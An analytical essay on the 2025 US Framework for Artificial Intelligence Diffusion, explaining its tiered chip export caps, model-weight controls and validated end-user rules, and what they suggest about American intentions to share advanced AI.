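# What the US AI Diffusion Rule Shows About Intentions to Share Advanced AI

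## The rule, its history, and how a regulation can show intent

The Diffusion Rule is the common name for the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule covered advanced AI chips and the model weights of the most capable AI systems, meaning the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It sorted the world into three groups, which most commentators call tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy chips without a licence once they had certified a few conditions. The bottom tier held Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. All other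 countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, were in a middle tier that could buy chips up to a limit. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it repealed most of the text on 19 November 2026.

Governments seldom put a number on how much of a technology they want other countries to have. BIS did so in this rule, for both countries and companies. The rule is therefore unusually good evidence of how American governments meant to distribute the power that comes with advanced AI, which speeches tend to leave vague.

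### What BIS controlled, and why

An export control makes it illegal to send a listed item abroad without permission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to impose these controls and directs the president to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, issues licenses and pursues violations. It can also grant a license exception, a standing permission to export without applying, or adopt a presumption of denial, which means it refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. The controls also cover resale from one foreign country to another and, under the foreign direct product rule, many goods that foreign factories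 make with American technology. That rule matters most here because factories in Taiwan produce most advanced AI chips.

The rule covers chips and weights because of how developers make a model. They first write its architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, as computer code. At this stage the model produces nonsense. They then train it by feeding it huge quantities of data while an algorithm checks the output and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve it. Using the finished model takes much less computing. The weights stay fixed while a person's input passes through the operations to produce an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that architectures and code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but that nobody can train a leading model without running thousands of advanced chips for months. This makes chips the scarce input to training and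 weights its valuable product.

Chips and weights also reach unauthorized users in different ways. A smuggler has to move chips physically, and BIS pointed to reports of Chinese companies buying them through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Weights are a computer file, so someone who steals them once can copy them anywhere, keep the model permanently, and more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. BIS therefore set a stricter policy for weights, but only for closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. It did not control published weights, and noted that it knew of no open-weight model above that threshold.

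BIS justified the limits on chips almost entirely by pointing to their use in training models. But the same chips also run models after training, and running a popular model for millions of people takes a great many of them. A cap on a country's chips therefore limits both how much AI it can create and how much it can run on its own soil, whatever BIS intended.

BIS set these ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), a unit that does not depend on any one product. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was high enough. TPP adds up across chips, so dividing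 a quota by 15,824 converts it to H100 equivalents. A small buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. This matches the White House estimate quoted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. TPP is a rough measure because it ignores memory speed, which BIS asked about separately when it vetted certain chip sales to China.

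### From October 2022 to November 2026

American controls on AI chips began with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, required companies to get a licence before sending China advanced chips or the machines that make them. In January 2023 the bureau extended the controls to Macau because it feared that goods would pass from there to the mainland. Later that year, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) described the aim as restricting China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights, and compared the bureau's method to a scalpel.

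In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip controls, with effect from that November. It extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also introduced a headquarters test, which required companies whose ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country to get a licence for these chips wherever they wanted to install them. In October 2024 BIS created a fast track for data centres that it had approved in advance, and that December it added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

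All these measures rested on the judgement that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of a few governments. The Diffusion Rule added the judgement that large numbers could also be dangerous elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this a logical extension of the earlier controls, and legally it was. But the earlier rules restricted exports based on who the buyer was, while the new one also restricted them based on how many chips the buyer already had, even in countries that the US had no dispute with.

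The rule never operated as planned. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. This announcement did not end the rule, although many people think it did. Commerce published two versions, saying in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. It later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. On 12 May 2026, GAO found that the rule "remains legally in effect". The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule because the government has five years to pursue a violation.

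This worried exporters as well as lawyers. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test from one part of the regulations to another, and exporters began to ask whether the test had lapsed when enforcement of the rule stopped. It had not, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips (the 2026 rule) took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

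The administration had called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", yet left it in the code for eighteen months. It may have wanted to keep the rule in reserve, or officials may have been unable to agree on a replacement. The delay fits both explanations equally well, so on its own it is weak evidence for either.

### When a provision reveals a motive

The rule can be examined for revealed intent, which is what a government's binding choices suggest it wants, as distinct from what it says it wants. The idea is close to revealed preference in economics, which infers what people want from what they buy. A provision in a regulation is good evidence of intent when it meets two conditions. First, the government should have had to give something up to adopt it, because a government that gives up nothing can adopt a measure for almost any reason or none. Second, rival motives should have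 led to different provisions, because a provision that fits every motive doesn't help identify the actual one.

At least five motives could lie behind a rule like this one: keeping chips from reaching China through third countries, keeping the United States ahead of even its allies, winning customers for American firms, holding back dangerous capabilities until safeguards exist, and spreading the benefits of AI abroad. BIS mentioned all five in some form in the preamble, the explanatory text before the binding articles, so someone who reads only the preamble can find support for any of them.

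The near-ban on chips for the bottom tier is weak evidence of intent, because it continued existing policy and even a government that cared mostly about spreading benefits might have kept it. A licence requirement for shipments to India is only slightly stronger evidence, since a government might want it either to prevent smuggling or to gain leverage over India. A ceiling that remains after the buyer has met every security demand is much stronger evidence. Fear of smuggling does not easily explain it, because the buyer has already addressed that concern, but a wish to stay ahead does. BIS set its allowances for vetted companies in the middle tier about one generation of models behind the frontier, and that choice needs more explanation than the licence requirement does.

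Cost is harder to judge, because a costly provision shows a strong motive only if the government expected the cost. Morrison Foerster recorded complaints from chip and AI executives, and from European Union officials who feared for their access to chips. The administration went ahead anyway, which suggests it wanted the rule enough to annoy people it would normally rather please. But it is unclear how high a cost it expected. In its statement of regulatory burdens, BIS put a figure only on paperwork, an extra 800 submissions, and gave none for lost sales.

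### Owning the means of AI and receiving its services

Much of the argument about the rule depends on a distinction between the means of AI, which are chips and model weights, and its services. Services are what people get from a model running on somebody else's machines, through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers.

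The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its strategy concerned the physical location of model weights and large computing clusters. People everywhere could still reach "the capabilities of even the most advanced AI models" through applications and APIs, on which BIS placed no new restrictions. The rule did not prevent a hospital in Nairobi from using the best American model on the day of its release. But a Kenyan company that wanted a copy of that model's weights faced a presumption of denial, and one that wanted enough chips to train a rival model would eventually have reached a limit.

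Holding a model's weights and the chips to run it gives more control than receiving the model as a service. The holder can run the model without permission, retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. A customer of the service can use it only as long as the provider, and the government with authority over the provider, allows. The provider can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests, raise the price or withdraw the service. BIS presented these facts as security arguments, and they are good ones, because a company can cut off a terrorist's API account but cannot recall stolen weights. The same facts also mean that a customer in Nairobi depends on the provider and that government.

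The rule left AI services unrestricted, which is strong evidence against the reading that Washington wanted to deny the middle tier the benefits of AI, because a government with that aim would have restricted services too. It shows little else about motive. Leaving APIs unrestricted lost the United States no trade and brought American companies revenue, so a government would have made the same choice whether it wanted to be generous, to help American business, or to have foreign users rely on American providers.

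The line between means and services blurs when a company rents out computing power. Rental is ordinarily a service, but a customer who rents enough computing power can train a model and keep its weights. BIS treated rental on that scale as a transfer of means and left smaller rentals alone. Top-tier companies that bought chips under the license exception had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent companies from outside the top tier enough computing power to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. BIS also warned American cloud providers that training such a model for such a customer was a red flag.

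BIS withheld only some of the means. It wrote that buyers in the middle tier would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", and anyone could download published weights. So the rule, roughly, shared the older means and the newest services but kept the newest means within a small group. BIS called the process "staged", which implies that the frontier models and clusters of the time would spread more widely later. If so, the middle tier would always have been catching up to where the leaders had recently been. The text leaves open whether it would ever have drawn level.

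### How far the evidence can go

One limit on what anyone can infer from the rule is that no single person or office intended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security described about a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. An official who feared smuggling could have approved the same ceiling as an official who wanted a permanent American lead. The agency that issues a rule may not even have drafted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the 2026 rule. "American intentions" is therefore shorthand for whatever survived bargaining among agencies.

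The rule's timing makes its strictness weaker evidence of intent. BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of government, and gave companies 120 days to comply. The officials responsible would therefore never have to refuse a licence to an angry ally or explain a chipmaker's lost sales to Congress. However, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client alert from another law firm, Gibson Dunn, called the rule the product of a broad interagency process, driven by concerns that would outlast the administration. Most of that work probably took place before anyone knew who would win the November 2024 election. The decision to publish in January may well have been a parting gesture, but the rule's design seems to have been more carefully considered.

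Compliance never became mandatory, so there is also no practice to examine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies could use some of the license exceptions from the first day. But the ceilings never stopped a shipment, and how BIS would have used its discretion, and for whom it would have relaxed the rule, is unknown. The text might also have changed, because it was an interim rule on which BIS had invited comments. The docket shows 67 of them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

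BIS set quotas only to the end of 2027 and planned to review later quotas every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, though the licence requirement itself had no end date. The rule is therefore decent evidence of what BIS wanted for the first three years or so, but poor evidence of what it wanted for the long run, when the distribution of AI might matter most.

Given these limits, we have to read the rule's text alongside other evidence. The binding articles are the best guide to what the drafters were prepared to impose, but they don't include the drafters' reasons. Officials gave reasons in public statements, but they chose them with an audience in mind, and nobody in the Biden administration was likely to tell allies that the purpose was to keep them a step behind. These statements are most useful where officials admitted something awkward or contradicted the articles.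 Foreign governments, companies and analysts read the rule closely because they had money and staff at stake. They are good sources on its likely effects but less reliable on its motives, since a chipmaker that stood to lose sales had every reason to call the policy hostile or foolish. Later conduct shows which buyers actually received chips, but nearly all of it was the Trump administration's. If that administration kept part of the policy without a political reason to do so, this suggests an aim that both administrations shared. Its departures from the rule are useful evidence about Trump's officials but reveal very little about Biden's.

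## How many chips each country could receive

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required a licence to send an advanced AI chip "to or within any destination worldwide", which covered sales to Britain and Japan as well as Kenya. BIS then relaxed the requirement almost completely for a few countries and partly for most. How many chips a country could receive therefore depended on these exceptions, in which the drafters had to decide which countries to trust and with how many chips.

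### The 18 allies

BIS listed the favoured countries in Supplement No. 5 to part 740 of the export regulations. Besides the United States and Canada, they are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand in the Asia-Pacific region, and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Finland.

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let a seller ship any number of chips without a licence to a buyer in one of these listed countries, as long as the buyer and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in listed countries. The buyer signed one certification for all later shipments, promising not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the list and not to use them for purposes the regulations already prohibited. The certification also included the promise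 about renting out computing power described in the previous section. The seller had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A German company could therefore buy 10,000 H100s without BIS seeing any paperwork in advance.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, says, "No restrictions apply to chip sales to 18 key allies and partners." That is roughly true of the first sale but not of resale. The German company could not resell its chips to a Polish one without US permission, even though both countries are in the EU single market, where goods normally move freely.

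Only ten of the European Union's 27 members are on the list. BIS left out the other 17, including Austria, Czechia, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states. It left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Israel, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the rule put Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

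BIS gave two criteria for the list. A government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests the country shared with the United States. BIS did not publish an assessment of any country against either criterion. CSIS inferred that BIS wanted partners whose export enforcement closely matched its own, and suggested that Switzerland might have been left out because it is neutral. Ireland is also neutral, though, and is on the list. Taiwan's inclusion is easier to explain because its factories make most of the chips.

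The length of the list is more revealing than any single omission. BIS already had a longer list of trusted destinations, Country Group A:5, which it used for other sensitive exports and which included India, Poland and Switzerland. The Diffusion Rule even refers to that group elsewhere, in the questions BIS would ask about certain chip sales to China. BIS could easily have given AIA to all of A:5, but it wrote a new list about half as long. So it must have wanted to trust fewer countries with large quantities of AI chips than with other technology. The second criterion may be the reason, because it concerns what a country would do with AI, and a country could fail it even if no chips were smuggled out.

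### The arms-embargoed countries

BIS kept the presumption of denial and the headquarters test for the bottom tier. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 countries in that tier besides Macau but leaves out Burma, which CSIS includes.

The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, which are not seen as contenders in AI. BIS reused its existing list of arms-embargoed countries, so Haiti's inclusion is weak evidence of what American officials thought of AI there. The listed countries could not use the exception for small orders either, so a hospital in Port-au-Prince faced the same presumption as a laboratory in Beijing.

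### The country cap

Every other country was in the middle tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, a commentary from another Washington think tank, puts the number of these countries at about 150, while Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, puts it at about 120. The higher figure looks right, because subtracting the countries in the top and bottom tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves 152.

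A buyer in one of these countries who wanted a large number of chips had to apply for a licence and attach a firm purchase order, so that nobody could reserve chips without a real sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would apply a presumption of approval as long as the total licensed for that country stayed within 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. The allocation was first come, first served, and BIS planned to publish a running total for each country on its website. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the limit. According to the preamble, chips that broke or left the country would stop counting.

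Once a country had reached its cap, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". For China, BIS wrote of a *presumption* of denial, which leaves the applicant some room to argue. Read literally, the rule would have held a Polish company that applied just after Poland reached its cap to a stricter standard than a Chinese company. BIS probably did not mean this, because in the preamble it told applicants who wanted to exceed a cap to name officials in their own government with whom Washington could negotiate.

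Such a negotiation could raise a country's cap by up to 100%. The regulation required the country's government to assure the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests. A White House fact sheet described broader terms, under which a government would align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with the United States. The preamble and articles on the cap increase do not mention clean energy, which has no obvious connection with smuggling. Its inclusion in the fact sheet suggests that at least some officials saw chips as a way to get other things from foreign governments.

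No government is known to have received the increase. The supplement has a heading for countries that had given assurances, but the codified text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, lists none under it. The heading is also empty in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked on 28 July 2025.

### What did not count towards the cap

The country cap did not apply to all the chips a country could receive. The most important exemption was the low-volume exception (License Exception Low Processing Performance), which allowed each recipient up to about 1,700 H100s a year. The White House confirmed that these orders would not count against national caps, and expected them to be the great majority of all orders.

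BIS tried to stop companies from abusing this exception. It defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the recipient, not through distributors, and had to notify BIS before sending more than about 200 H100s at once. But BIS set no limit on the number of recipients in a country. Ten unrelated companies that each used the full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have received about 51,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than the cap for the whole country.

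Less powerful chips did not count towards the cap. *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, gives the example of Nvidia's H20, which falls below the control threshold. The H20 is slow at training, but its fast memory makes it quite good at running finished models. A middle-tier country could have bought as many as it liked, so the cap restricted the running of models less than one would expect from its TPP figure.

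Chips bought by companies that BIS had approved as validated end users did not count either, and these companies had much larger quotas of their own.

The table converts the main quantities into numbers of chips. It includes Nvidia's B300 because that was the standard chip in early 2026. According to The Decoder's January 2026 news report *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than a tenth. The B300 column uses a TPP of 60,000 per chip, the value implied by CSIS's conversions.

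| Provision | TPP | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| AIA certification goes to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 | 4,200 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap after the full increase | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 26,300 |

BIS set the cap in units of computing power, so a country that bought newer chips would have received fewer of them but about the same amount of computing. CSIS was therefore mostly mistaken to present the fall from about 50,000 chips to about 13,000 as a cap that shrank as hardware improved. It had a smaller point, because much of the B300's high TPP comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which are more useful for running models than for training them. A country that wanted to train models would have lost something by spending its cap on B300s. The more serious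 loss was that a capped country would have fallen behind companies elsewhere, which could keep buying more chips every year.

### The same cap for India and Estonia

BIS gave every middle-tier country the same 790 million TPP, whatever its population, wealth or need. India, with about 1.46 billion people, could have licensed about 34 H100 equivalents per million inhabitants. Brazil could have licensed about 235 per million, and Switzerland about 5,500. Estonia, with fewer than 1.4 million people, could have licensed about 36,000 per million, more than a thousand times as many as India.

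CSIS estimated that the cap of 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion to fill, more than most governments or companies in the middle tier were likely to spend on the chips in three years. The cap was too high to matter much for Estonia, but it was a serious constraint for India. BIS did not try to distribute chips by population, and nothing in the rule suggests that it wanted to favour Estonia.

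The origin of the number is less clear. BIS explained that it had calculated the quotas for validated companies from the size of the clusters needed to train leading models, but it gave no such explanation for the country cap. The drafters seem to have started from 50,000 H100s, since 50,000 times the H100's TPP, rounded to 15,800, is exactly 790 million. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, criticized the methods and variables behind the country allocations as ambiguous. That criticism seems fair, because a round number applied to about 150 countries looks more like a choice than the result of a calculation.

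### The cap and the largest clusters

BIS promised that 50,000 H100s would be enough to train models just behind the frontier. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of a chip's rated speed. At this rate, 49,900 H100s perform about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. By this rough calculation, they would need about 5 million seconds, or two months, to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

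So a middle-tier country that put its whole cap into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold BIS used to define the next generation, though this would have been difficult in practice because every buyer without validated status shared the cap. A single recipient that relied on one year of the low-volume exception would have needed nearly five years to do the same training with its 1,700 H100s. This calculation supports BIS's description of those quantities as well below what the most advanced models required.

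The growth of clusters elsewhere would have kept a capped country behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. The record has doubled about every seven months. When BIS published the rule, a country's entire three-year cap equalled half the capacity of the largest American data centre, and five months later it equalled a sixth.

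By November 2026 the gap was much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of one of China's largest AI data centres, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. The country cap is about 4% of that. Colossus 2 could in principle complete the two-month training run described above in two or three days. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling at the same pace until the end of 2027, when the quotas were due to expire, the cap will equal about 1% of that site's capacity.

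Companies' computing power has grown just as quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or about 34 times the cap for one country.

BIS expected this growth. It wrote that leading developers planned clusters many times larger by the end of the decade, and it scheduled quarterly increases until 2027 in the quotas for validated companies, but not in the country cap. The drafters therefore knew that a country without validated companies would fall further behind each year, at least until they reviewed the allocation for 2028. They may have seen this as a drawback of the cap or as its purpose.

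### The cap and the world's stock of AI chips

AI computing was already very concentrated when BIS wrote the rule. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on individual systems, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. That left about 10% for all other countries, including America's allies. Epoch AI reported similar shares for May 2025 and said Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles.

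The estimate of the American share may be too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* acknowledges that its coverage is low, and the computing power of companies that publicise their clusters is easier to count. CSIS used data-centre capacity figures from the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis. These put just over half of AI capacity in the United States and more than 75% in the top tier as a whole. In both sets of figures, the middle tier has a small share.

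A chip's location also doesn't determine who controls it. A chip in Malaysia may belong to an American company, and someone in Brazil can rent one in Virginia. The country cap affected where chips were but did little to change who owned them. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, wherever they had installed it.

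For most middle-tier countries, the cap was far above the capacity they already had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, gives world capacity as 17.1 million H100 equivalents and growth as 3.3 times per year. If the first figure describes the end of 2025, the world had about 5.2 million when the rule appeared. Even if the whole of the remaining 10% had been in the middle tier, which is too generous, 150 countries would have averaged about 3,500 each, or 7% of a cap.

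Many countries had much less than the average. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of the AI chips that public cloud companies offer for rent, which sorted countries into a "Compute North" that could develop AI, a "Compute South" that could mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Countries in the Compute Desert lacked money, electricity or customers, so raising or abolishing the cap would not have helped them.

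The caps of 150 countries added up to about 7.5 million H100 equivalents, more than the whole world had at the time. This total makes the rule look more generous than it was, because countries could not transfer their unused allowances. India, for example, could not use what Paraguay or Malawi did not need.

In practice, the cap would have restricted countries where large data centres were planned. CSIS named India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and judged that Malaysia would be hit hardest. SemiAnalysis expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder, 15 million H100 equivalents use a little over 10,000 megawatts. At that rate, all the chips allowed under a country's cap would use about 35 megawatts, or perhaps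 twice as much if they were older chips. The cap would therefore have covered at most a few percent of Malaysia's planned AI capacity. The rest would have had to come from validated companies or the low-volume exception, or it would have gone unbuilt.

Some middle-tier countries stood to gain from the rule. Since 2023, buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip. The Diffusion Rule gave them the low-volume exception and a presumption of approval up to the cap. For Poland and Switzerland, which had previously needed no licence, the same terms were more restrictive. Moving both groups to the same terms is hard to reconcile with the idea that BIS simply wanted to deny chips to everyone outside the top tier.

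The caps fixed the amount of AI computing a country could receive, not its share of the world total, so the distribution would still have changed. A country that had filled its cap on the first day would have had about 1% of the world's AI computing. If the total went on growing 3.3 times per year, that share would have fallen to about 0.03% by the end of 2027. Countries with almost no AI computing could have grown quickly, while those close to the cap would have lost ground to the top tier. The United States and its allies would probably have kept or increased their lead, and the middle tier would probably have become more equal because its most ambitious members could not have pulled away from the rest.

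### Which motives fit the numbers

Fear of smuggling explains part of this design. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. If officials cannot reliably track chips after export, they can reduce smuggling by allowing fewer to be exported. CSIS interpreted the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every route.

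But if BIS had worried only about smuggling, it would probably have varied the cap according to each country's risk. Instead, it gave Switzerland the same cap as Malaysia. It would also have hesitated to leave the total of small orders unlimited, since splitting a purchase among front companies is an obvious way to smuggle. The restrictions on distributors and subsidiaries only partly addressed this.

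The equal cap fits even less well with a wish to spread the benefits of AI. A government with that aim would surely have considered population, and might have given something to poor countries that could not afford chips. The low-volume exception is better evidence for this motive, because it let universities and hospitals buy chips without a licence. But the United States gave up little by allowing it, and it pleased American chipmakers.

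The equal cap makes most sense if the drafters were worried about large clusters. Training a frontier model takes as many chips in Estonia as in India, so a limit aimed at clusters need not vary with population. The low-volume exception follows the same logic, since it allowed a country any number of small buyers but did not let any one of them accumulate enough chips to train a leading model within a few years. The drafters may also have chosen a single round number to avoid ranking 150 governments, which would have taken months and offended most of them.

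Even if large clusters were the main concern, officials might have wanted either to delay dangerous capabilities until safeguards existed or to keep the United States ahead. Both aims call for a limit on clusters abroad, but neither fits the rule perfectly. If safety had been the only aim, BIS would presumably have placed safety requirements on developers in the top tier, but the AIA certification did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. If an American lead had been the only aim, BIS would have capped chip sales to France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were more capable rivals than almost any country in the middle tier, but it let companies based there buy as many chips as they wanted. This suggests that officials either wanted to share the lead with close allies or trusted those allies with dangerous technology, though the quantities alone are not enough to tell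 which.

The cap was the default for buyers whom BIS had not vetted, so how tightly it constrained a country depended on how many companies could pass the vetting. Even a government that gave Washington every assurance it asked for could license only about 100,000 H100 equivalents for unvetted buyers. That would have been half the size of the largest data centre in February 2025 and less than a tenth the size of the largest by late 2026. This limit suggests an intention to stay ahead, but BIS also wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify as validated end users, which were exempt from the cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs think tank, saw that exemption as an incentive to adopt American standards. One validated company could have reached about 320,000 H100 equivalents in a single country by 2027, more than six times the country's cap before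 any increase.

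## Which companies could own the data centres and hold the model weights

A company needed validated status to build a very large data centre in a middle-tier country. BIS was much stricter about which companies could hold the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company from the middle tier might have been allowed to own several hundred thousand advanced chips, but it would not have been entitled to a copy of a frontier model, however thoroughly it was vetted.

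### The headquarters test

The 2023 headquarters test excluded companies based in a few hostile or embargoed countries. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept that test and added a second, under which a company got the best terms only if it and its ultimate parent were based in one of the 19 top-tier countries.

Three companies planning identical data centres in Frankfurt could therefore have faced different rules. A German company could have bought its chips without a licence. An Indian company would have needed either a licence or validated status, and a Chinese company would have faced a presumption of denial. A company could not avoid these restrictions by using a German subsidiary, because a subsidiary took its parent's nationality. A German firm that belonged to a Swiss group, for example, counted as Swiss.

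The test also affected who could use a middle-tier country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval for top-tier companies that applied for a licence, wherever they wanted to build. But its guidance said that chips licensed to any company without validated status would count towards the host country's cap. Since BIS filled the caps first come, first served, an American company without that status could have used up Malaysia's cap before a Malaysian one applied.

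### Universal and national users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split its October 2024 fast track for data centres into two kinds of validated end user. Only companies based in top-tier countries could become universal validated end users, a status that a BIS press release described as a single authorization to build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. Companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier could become national validated end users, but they needed a separate authorization for each country where they wanted to build.

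Applications for either status had to come from the owner of the chips. If another company operated the data centre, the operator needed validated status too. This made it harder for an unvetted company to run a large cluster by having a vetted company own the chips.

BIS made the process easier for universal applicants. It aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days and promised not to add conditions beyond its published guidelines. Once approved, a universal user had to give 180 days' notice before receiving chips at a new site and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS kept the right to require a licence for such moves.

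National applicants got no deadline and could face extra conditions, depending on the country. Unlike universal applicants, they had to list their current and potential customers. They also had to explain how they would verify that their chips stayed in the authorized country. BIS suggested measuring the ping time, which is how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a nearby secure server, because a long delay would show that someone had moved the chip.

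The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidelines for validated users also made companies eligible for national status only if their government had an arrangement with the United States (Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations). Another article said only that Washington "may" seek assurances before it granted the status, so it is unclear how strictly BIS would have applied this requirement. If either government ended an arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of the national users it covered and stop universal users from operating in the partner country.

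Officials kept preparing for both kinds of user after the change of president. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a notice to exporters dated 29 January, announced separate filing codes for shipments to universal and national users. This was probably routine administration, so it is weak evidence of whether the Trump administration supported the scheme.

### Where a universal user could build

BIS limited how a universal user could spread its computing power across the world:

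- It could place at most 25% outside the top tier.
- It could place at most 7% in any one country outside the top tier.
- If it was based in the United States, it could place at most 50% outside the United States.

Each limit is a share of the TPP of all the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. An American company with one million H100 equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed at most 250,000 in the middle tier. No middle-tier country could have received more than 70,000 of these, so the company would have needed at least four such countries to place all 250,000. It could then have put up to another 250,000 in allied countries such as Japan or Norway.

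Under these limits, a universal user needed at least three chips of equal power in the top tier for every chip it installed in the middle tier. An American company had to keep at least two of those three in the United States.

Only American companies had to favour their own country, even over close allies. A German or Japanese universal user faced the 25% and 7% limits but had no duty to keep any chips at home, so it could have put them all in the United States.

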